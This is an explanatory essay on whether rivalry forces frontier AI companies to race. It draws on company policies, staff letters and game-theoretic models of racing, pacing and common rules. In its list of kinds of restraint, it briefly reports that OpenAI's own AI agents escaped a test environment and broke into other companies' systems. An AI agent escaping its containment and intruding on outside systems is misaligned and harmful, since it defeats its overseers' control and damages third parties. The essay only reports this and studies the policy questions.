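# Does competition force AI companies to adopt every capability, or can they choose restraint?

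## The claim that AI companies must race or fail

A handful of companies, known as frontier companies, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies compete for customers, money and researchers. Several of their leaders warn that AI could help attackers build biological weapons or escape human control. When asked why they do not slow down, they usually answer that competition leaves them little choice, because a company that holds back alone falls behind and a rival builds the same thing anyway.

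Restraint is a company's choice not to build, release or sell something it could, or to delay it or offer it to fewer people. Restraint is unilateral when rivals are not bound to do the same. A common rule binds every competing company, by law or by enforceable agreement. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Pacing means advancing them more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

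### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Elon Musk said that if a company does not race towards AI while its competitor does, "they will crush you", as Conn (2017) reported in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Anthropic made a stronger version of the argument in February 2026, while withdrawing an earlier promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage in which Anthropic considers what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them. Then "the developers with the weakest protections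 would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make advanced models safe. On this view, restraint is counterproductive because it gives less careful developers the lead.

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a narrower exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

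By July 2026, staff at rival companies were making this claim together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A joint call for slower development followed in September. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, a company slowing alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

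These people know the pressure firsthand, but they also benefit if the public believes they have no choice. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

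The opposing idea is the "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety practices prompt its rivals to improve theirs. Anthropic (2026) says companies in such a race have incentives to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Hiring can create this pressure. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. By the fifth such refusal, Amodei says, the other company is sick of hearing it and soon has a team doing the same thing. Companies can also imitate a rival's policies. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require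 such documents.

That sequence suggests that Anthropic influenced its rivals, but the claim is Anthropic's own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same dangers and the same public worry, and might have written their frameworks anyway. The practices that Anthropic lists as having spread, written policies and filters that block help with biological weapons, also require fairly little sacrifice. None of its examples shows a rival slowing its research. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, calls the race to the top the "load-bearing" part of the company's founding argument and thinks it conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company valued at $380 billion by February 2026. Anthropic could also influence its rivals for the worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, raises the worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their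 own commitments.

Amodei holds both positions. In the November 2026 essay that describes the hiring practice, he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent only if a single company can adopt some kinds of restraint on its own but not others.

### Three claims in one

"Race or fail" combines three claims, each of which could be true or false separately. The first is that a company that holds back loses customers, capital or staff. The second is that one company's restraint does not reduce the total danger, because rivals will develop what it does not. The third, which people infer from the first two, is that no company can hold back alone.

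Restraint does seem to cost money at times. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this "had real commercial consequences". Yet the company survived. Fore reports that its share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion and that its market value reached $1.35 trillion. The claim that companies cannot choose restraint holds only if restraint would push them out of the frontier group, not merely hurt them.

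The statement about rivals filling the gap is the replacement argument, the idea that refusing to do something is pointless because a rival will do it instead. A case from early 2026 seems at first to fit it well. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios reported. The military had a replacement supplier, but whether it gained the uses Anthropic had refused depends on the contract. OpenAI says that it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say that its terms leave broad room for surveillance. Replacement can be complete, partial or late, and the remaining danger differs in each case. If the leading company stops its research and the runner-up takes eight months to reach the same point,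 the world gains eight months, though the value of that delay is uncertain.

Whether restraint hurts a company is also a separate question from whether a rival will do the work instead. A refusal might please customers and still change nothing because a rival takes the contract. A long delay by a clear leader might ruin that company but benefit everyone else. Even where restraint is both costly and futile, people can dispute what follows. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, accepts that a company can lose out in the market by behaving responsibly and concludes that governments must regulate. In her view, "somebody else will do it" is close to the textbook reason for having collective rules.

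People who draw this conclusion also tend to assume that holding back means stopping entirely and for good. Irving (2026) objects to this assumption in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Under Irving's plan, one frontier company stops its capability research on its own terms and moves the staff to alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) and to products. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training. This limits its loss, though a rival could use even a short pause to catch up.

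### What a company can hold back, and who pushes against it

The answer may differ for each kind of restraint:

- Slowing frontier research. OpenAI paused model training after its own AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
- Delaying a release, as Anthropic did with the first Claude.
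- Limiting who gets access. Anthropic restricted Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities.
- Leaving out a product feature. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) has an invented example, a drone maker that rushes out software whose popular "interpretability" feature gives misleading explanations. Shipping without that feature would be restraint.
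- Refusing a customer, such as the US military.
- Spending more on safety. Amodei writes, in an essay that Lockwood excerpts, that Anthropic's reports on the risks of each model often run to hundreds of pages and take effort that could have gone into "maximal commercial advantage".

Some of these restraints may cost nothing overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app rose to first place in the US app store charts, and Axios judged it unclear whether either that refusal or the limits on Mythos had reduced Anthropic's revenue. The app's rise is weak evidence, because most downloads of a free app do little to replace the revenue from a government contract.

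Anthropic reports that it put its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and "at reasonable costs". But it also cites the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Competition is only part of that obstacle, because even a company with no rivals would still not know how to build the protection.

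Customers press for better and cheaper models. Investors want a return on very large sums, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Staff can push companies toward racing or toward restraint. In 2025 Anthropic was winning engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes rivals using very high pay and strict noncompete terms to try to keep researchers. If Amodei is right that many recruits came for Anthropic's safety practices, a company that drops such practices might lose staff.

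Governments also push companies both towards restraint and away from it. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after its refusal. In the same year, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another, Nolan reports. Companies that agree to hold back together may look like a cartel under competition law, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation. US companies also face pressure from foreign rivals, above all in China, where developers release capable models for anyone to download. A US law could bind every US company without reducing that pressure.

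### Which game the companies are playing

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the value a player puts on an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The example below uses invented payoffs for two companies, A and B, with A's payoff first.

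| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. If B shows restraint, A's payoff is 4 for racing and 3 for restraint. If B races, A's payoff is 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. The same is true for B, so both race, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Each then gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint. A promise does not help, because each company gains by breaking it, so they need a common rule with penalties.

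The coordination game changes a single payoff, the reward for racing against a rival that holds back, from 4 to 2. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* exceeds one half. In this game, reliable inspection might be enough to sustain joint restraint without any penalty.

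Axios calls the position of the AI companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. But a coordination game has those features too, as the table shows. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a company still want to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and the companies' own statements conflict on whether they would. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company expects that it would slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, which fits a coordination game. The same essay warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. A company's stated willingness to stop if others stop is weak evidence in any case, since the company gives up nothing by announcing it while the others are still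 going.

Payoffs can also change. OpenAI's 2019 post lists five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and each affects either *p* or a payoff in the table. High trust raises *p*. A larger shared benefit from safe development raises the 3 that each company gets when both restrain. Low exposure, or little harm to a company when its rival cheats, raises the 0 it gets in that case. If that 0 rises to 0.5 in the coordination game, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will restrain. Low advantage from cheating reduces the 4 a company gets by cheating while its rival restrains. A shared downside, such as an accident that destroys public trust in the whole industry, reduces the 1 that each gets when neither restrains.

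Suppose instead that customers reward the safer company, so that in the coordination game the payoff for restraint against a racing rival rises from 0 to 2. Then A should choose restraint whatever B does. Companies that try to win or keep customers by being visibly safer than their rivals are betting on payoffs like these. Advocates of a race to the top hope that one company's example can create such payoffs.

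All these payoffs belong to the companies, but much of the danger is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the decision-makers. The OpenAI paper points out that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, so carmakers have their own reason to fit them. But if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, its other customers may notice nothing wrong with the product. The psychologist Joshua Greene described the result to Conn as raising the probability of a common bad in order to raise the probability of a private good. Two companies could therefore both be content to race even if everyone else wanted them to stop.

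### What each kind of evidence can settle

An economist can model a race to learn which payoffs lead to racing and which to restraint, but has to assume the payoffs. Experimenters can set the payoffs and observe what people or AI models do, but volunteers playing for small stakes may act differently from a board of directors with billions at risk. Surveys record what customers and staff say they want, but people often say they would pay for safety and then choose products based on price.

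Market data come closer to real behaviour, since they record what customers did after a company held back. But it is hard to separate the effect of the restraint from everything else that happened that month, including the publicity. Other industries have decades of experience with both voluntary standards and law, but aircraft and nuclear plants took years to design and build, while AI companies replace their models within months. AI companies' own decisions are the most direct evidence of how much restraint a frontier company can sustain. These decisions are few, the companies supply most of the accounts, and nobody can observe what a rival would have done if the company had chosen differently.

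## Economic models in which rivalry speeds every company up

In most of the economic models below, companies race faster than they would if they chose a speed together. The models differ on how much one company achieves by slowing down alone and whether its rivals then slow down too.

### Precautions that cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners, because teams usually differ in capability by more than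 any of them could gain by dropping its precautions.

Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is called enmity, *e*, in the model. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams happens 1/*n* of the time. Teams stop cutting safety when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, that is, at

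*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded field seldom wins, so its own recklessness seldom costs it anything, while the gain from a small edge stays the same.

The formulas in the report give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
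| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity helps a great deal. With *e* at 0.5, five teams that know nothing run a 20% risk instead of 60%.

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. A leader who is only slightly ahead then has to drop nearly all its precautions, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking none. At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.3. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the weak teams take the risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

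Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the harm from knowledge to an extreme assumption in the older model, that even the tiniest lead wins for certain. If luck also plays a part, companies that learn they are far apart cut fewer corners, and this can outweigh the extra corner-cutting by companies that learn they are close. When it does, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk. The version with luck seems closer to the AI industry, where a customer can switch to a model that comes out three months later. When Emery and colleagues also allowed the loser's AI to do harm, the race became more dangerous, partly because each company could leave the safety work to the other.

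### Racing towards something with a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which companies divide a limited budget between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. The logic is similar to that of the crowded field above. Safety spending benefits a firm mainly if that firm reaches AGI first, and each new rival makes that less likely.

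They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does so, yet the firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, while a firm that watches a rival win can expect −12. Every firm would prefer the payoff of 0 it gets if nobody builds AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one that does. Dziuda gave a similar explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, saying that if a catastrophe will hit firms whether they take part or not, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

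In this example the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the choice. If it costs 300 instead of 30, the winner expects −114 and the loser −120, so winning is still better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result for the timing of deployment, because the cost of catastrophe enters every player's payoff equally, cancels out, and deters nobody. If that were right, it would explain why company leaders can describe terrible dangers and go on building. But the cost cancels out only if a firm's own decision doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. If dropping out makes the race slower or safer for everyone, the danger affects the firm's decision again. The result therefore assumes the replacement argument and cannot be evidence for it.

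Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources, such as money and chips, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may make development safer because firms can pursue both speed and safety. A government that rations computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.

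In the model, a firm can also sometimes gain by committing to go slower and spend more on safety, because its rivals, now under less pressure, should slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues did not study such a commitment, but their equations can be applied to one. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If one team instead commits visibly and irrevocably to complete safety before the other chooses, the other's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, and the probability of disaster falls to 12%. The cautious team wins only a third of the time, but its wins are always safe, so its expected payoff rises to 0.33.

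The outcome depends on how the rival responds. If the rival does not believe the promise and stays at 0.5, the cautious team's payoff halves to 0.125 and the probability of disaster falls only to 44%. A commitment that a company can revise when rivals advance, as Anthropic revised its promise to pause, gives a rival little reason to change its behavior.

With a common rule, companies no longer have to take it on trust that their rivals will hold back, so they have a selfish reason to want one. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On that reading, a company that races while asking for rules is not necessarily hypocritical, though its request doesn't prove concern for the public either.

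### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of these effects in a modeled race among three companies. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power ("compute") to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

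Gan measures the danger that builds up over the period as cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39, for example, means a 75% chance. Part of the hazard accrues every month that a powerful model is in use. The rest accrues with each step up in capability, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts. In the calibration, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

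Slower research therefore lets companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also keeps them exposed to the risk at that level for longer. The difference between these opposing effects is *V*, the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. When companies spend half their compute on research, *V* is about 8.3%, which is 10.8% from the extra knowledge minus 2.6% from the extra exposure (the parts are rounded). If all three companies took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

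Four more quantities decide whether a company accepts that month:

- *N* is the number of companies.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a reward loses value if it comes a month later.
- *κ*, the contest sensitivity, measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against any one rival by e^*κ*.
- *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. The remainder belongs to the companies whether they win or lose.

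Suppose one company speeds up just enough to arrive a month early. Its own research becomes more hazardous by *V*. Gan treats each company as the source of an equal part of the industry's hazard, so the danger to everybody rises by *V*/*N*. In exchange, the company receives its reward a month sooner, which is worth *r*. Its odds of the prize improve too. Among equals its chance of winning is 1/*N*, and a month's lead adds *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*) to that chance. As a proportion of everything the company expects to receive, this gain comes to *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The company goes on speeding up until cost and gain are equal:

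*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Under a common rule, all the companies arrive a month earlier or later together. The hazard changes by the whole of *V*, each reward changes by *r*, and nobody's odds move, since somebody wins the prize at any speed. The best common speed for the companies is the one at which

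*V* = *r*.

The right-hand side of each condition is a hurdle, the minimum amount by which a month of delay must reduce the hazard before anyone will accept it. Gan uses three companies, an *r* of 0.25% a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. The term *Nr* is then 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the contest term is 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month when companies race, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Competing companies require a reduction in hazard 33 times as large as they would if they decided together.

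Two things raise the hurdle. The first is the hazard externality. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, which raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. The second is business stealing, a gain that one company makes only by taking customers or a prize from another. It accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, even though the three companies as a group gain nothing when one overtakes another.

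| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With four companies, each divides all its compute between research and safety, leaving none for customers. Each added company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each counts as its own. Gan assumes here that the number of companies doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed. If each company instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, a newcomer can lead the others to do less research, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

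The common rule in the table is close to a halt. Takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, so even a tiny share of it becomes large. Investors might not pay for that growth if new models stopped appearing. A milder rule, which can delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

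Gan shows that the share of the danger attributed to business stealing depends on whether one removes it before or after making companies count all the hazard of their own research. If the prize stops depending on speed first, companies cut research to 0.33% and the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop that the common rule would achieve. If companies count all the hazard first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total drop. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed. Making companies liable for the harm they cause would therefore slow the race considerably even if the prize still depended on speed.

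In theory, open publication removes both forces. If every company publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, no company can get ahead, so there is no prize to steal. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so it spreads the danger and the earlier arrival it causes in the same proportion. The company therefore weighs the two as a common rule would, and the condition becomes *V* = *r*.

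Gan notes that in practice a company that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes, and that one that holds some research back has a reason to race using what it withheld. Gan adds that foreign rivals would read the findings too. If only one company published everything, it would just help its rivals, so full openness would need a common rule. The model also covers only the danger that AI escapes control, and leaves out the danger that people misuse published capabilities, for example to build a biological weapon.

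### When one of three companies slows down

In Gan's most direct test of unilateral restraint, one company cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the level set by the common rule, while the other two remain free to choose their own levels. Those two also cut their research, from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three, so one company acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction.

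Milder restraint by one company achieves a similar fraction, 30%, of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If one company cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, while a rule holding every company to 10% would lower it to 52%.

In this model, then, one company's restraint reduces the risk considerably, contrary to the replacement argument. Most of the reduction comes directly from the company that slows down. If its two rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their own slowdown accounts for only four of the 18 points. But the direct effect follows from the assumption that each company is a separate source of a third of the danger. If the danger came mainly from whichever company arrived first, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that dropped out would achieve little unless the others changed their behaviour.

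The two rivals slow down because, with the third company no longer in contention, each already has an even chance of the prize. Pulling further ahead would add less, relative to what each can already expect, than when its chance was one in three. The hurdle for these two companies falls from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month, and they settle at a slower speed.

This reaction is sensitive to the number of companies, *N*, and to the size of the prize, *Π*, relative to the value *B* that each company keeps even if it loses. Gan shows that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two companies the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three companies it is 3, which is the ratio Gan uses, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown. With four companies it is 8, so a small slowdown by one makes the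 others speed up if the prize is worth less than eight times what a loser keeps.

Gan's result differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly because they make different comparisons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a commitment with an unrestrained race and find that it can sometimes leave the firms better off. Gan compares it with a rule for everybody and finds that it falls far short. These findings are compatible, but the mechanisms also differ. In the budget model, a firm that commits to caution puts more into safety, and its rivals can then do the same. In Gan's model, every company's safety share stays at 5%, and the compute that a company frees goes to its customers. One company's speed affects another's choice only through the odds of winning the prize, which is a much weaker link. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a real company that slows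 down moves its people to safety work, as Irving's plan for a unilateral pause proposes, and on whether its rivals then do the same.

Gan does not report how much restraint lowers a company's own expected payoff, but we can calculate it from the payoff formula. If a company cuts its research to 10% of compute, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. But everyone, including the company, becomes more likely to survive, so its expected payoff falls by less than 2%. If it cuts research to 0.06%, its chance of winning falls to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth.

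These losses are smaller than "race or fail" suggests because the model assumes that a company that loses the race still keeps *B*, a third of what the prize is worth. If losing meant bankruptcy, *B* would be zero, and a company that nearly stopped its research would give up almost everything. The model does not show whether a company in second place in AI would do well or slowly fail, which is much of what the companies and their critics disagree about.

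### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the baseline an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The racing speed is also an input. Gan assumes that companies put 50% of their compute into research, then picks the value of *κ* that makes 50% their best choice. The model therefore gives no evidence that companies race at this speed, or that commercial rivalry is the reason. It shows that if they do, and if a month of delay is worth 8.3%, discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points, leaving 7.5 to be explained by something else. Gan attributes those 7.5 points to the contest for the prize, but they could equally reflect fear of China or a company's belief that the world is safer if it wins.

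Or the companies may simply think the danger is smaller. When Gan lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% and fits the model again, the results change considerably:

| | 75% danger | 25% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, % a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
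| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share if speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

A common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition matters less because when delay adds less safety, a smaller advantage is enough to make companies hurry. Gan's racing condition requires a year's head start to multiply a company's odds by 2.5 at 75%, but by only about 1.1 at 25%.

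If the danger is below about 11.8%, companies would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed. At 10%, for example, a month of delay is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that discounting and the hazard externality supply by themselves. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5 to 10%, below that threshold. Gan argues that the relevant figure should be higher, since the surveys do not take a full-speed takeoff as given. Still, a company whose leaders privately believed the danger was 10% would race without any pressure from rivals. It could then blame competition for a choice it would have made anyway, and an outsider who saw only its speed could not tell whether competition was the cause.

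The advantage from a head start matters just as much when the danger stays at 75%. If it is half as large as Gan assumes, three companies racing freely put 8% of their compute into research and the risk drops to 49%. If it is twice as large, they put in the maximum of 95%. Nobody has measured this advantage for AI companies. Takeoff might also be too quick for the calibration, because if it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes 50% research the companies' best choice. With *κ* still at 0.075 and a 12-month takeoff, the companies again put 95% into research.

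The model also makes the strong assumption that safety effort is fixed at 5%. Gan tests this assumption by requiring every company to spend 25% on safety. The companies respond by raising research from 50% to 75% of their compute, because progress has become less dangerous, and the risk falls only to 54%. A common rule on speed, with the same safety spending, would lower the risk to 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to have little effect on speed.

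Companies might also choose to spend more on safety without being required to. They certainly would if Gan's model allowed it, because the payoff leaves out customers' payments, so compute that serves customers earns the companies nothing. A real company that cuts research has more compute to sell, which would make restraint cheaper than the model implies. But the AI it sells would also be older, and its customers may leave, which would make restraint more expensive. Gan's results are therefore little help in judging whether a company that holds back loses revenue in the meantime. The common rule sets the speed that is best for the companies. Patients waiting for a drug that AI might discover could want a faster pace, and people who own no shares but could die in a catastrophe could want a slower one.

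The discount rate, *r*, may also vary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk. In Gan's equations, an increase in *r* raises the racing hurdle *N* times as much as it raises the common rule's hurdle.

Companies in these models also make one choice and keep it. In Gan's model, each company keeps the same research share throughout, and Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that the two older models are also static. Real companies watch each other and can speed up again within weeks if a rival cheats, which may make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

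Rivalry can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies deploy an AI system whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings an advantage, companies deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a company can also learn from a rival's experience whether such a system is safe, which gives it a reason to wait and let the rival take the risk. The companies may then deploy less than would maximize their joint profit.

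## Economic models of when restraint pays

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other as they go, and two firms interested only in profit will sometimes slow down without any law requiring it. Customers and courts can also make restraint profitable, but much more for some dangers than for others.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a yearly risk *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This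 risk may grow with the distance above the threshold, but the formulas below assume the simplest case, a constant risk.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does, with *α* larger than *β*. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β* a year. If both move along the threshold, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but without risk. Pacing together is better for both firms when the risk they avoid is at least as large as the growth they give up:

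*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

A firm whose rival races regardless needs a stronger reason to slow down. Suppose it is ahead and stands exactly on the threshold. Slowing to the threshold's speed costs it (1 − *g*)*α*, because its own progress slows while its rival's does not. In return it gets a spell without danger, which ends when the rival catches up. This is worthwhile only when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

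In an invented example, a year of full-speed progress by a firm raises its profit at a rate of 60%, the same progress by its rival lowers it at a rate of 40%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 × (60% − 40%) = 10% and 0.5 × 60% = 30%.

| Yearly disaster risk above the threshold | What two self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Race |
| 10% to 30% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
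| Above 30% | Pace, since always racing is no longer a best response |

When the yearly risk of disaster is below 10%, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, so competition does not trap them and a common rule would cost them money. The public might still want a rule, because the firms count only their own lost profits. At a risk of 8% a year, both would choose to race, although a disaster within ten years would be more likely than not.

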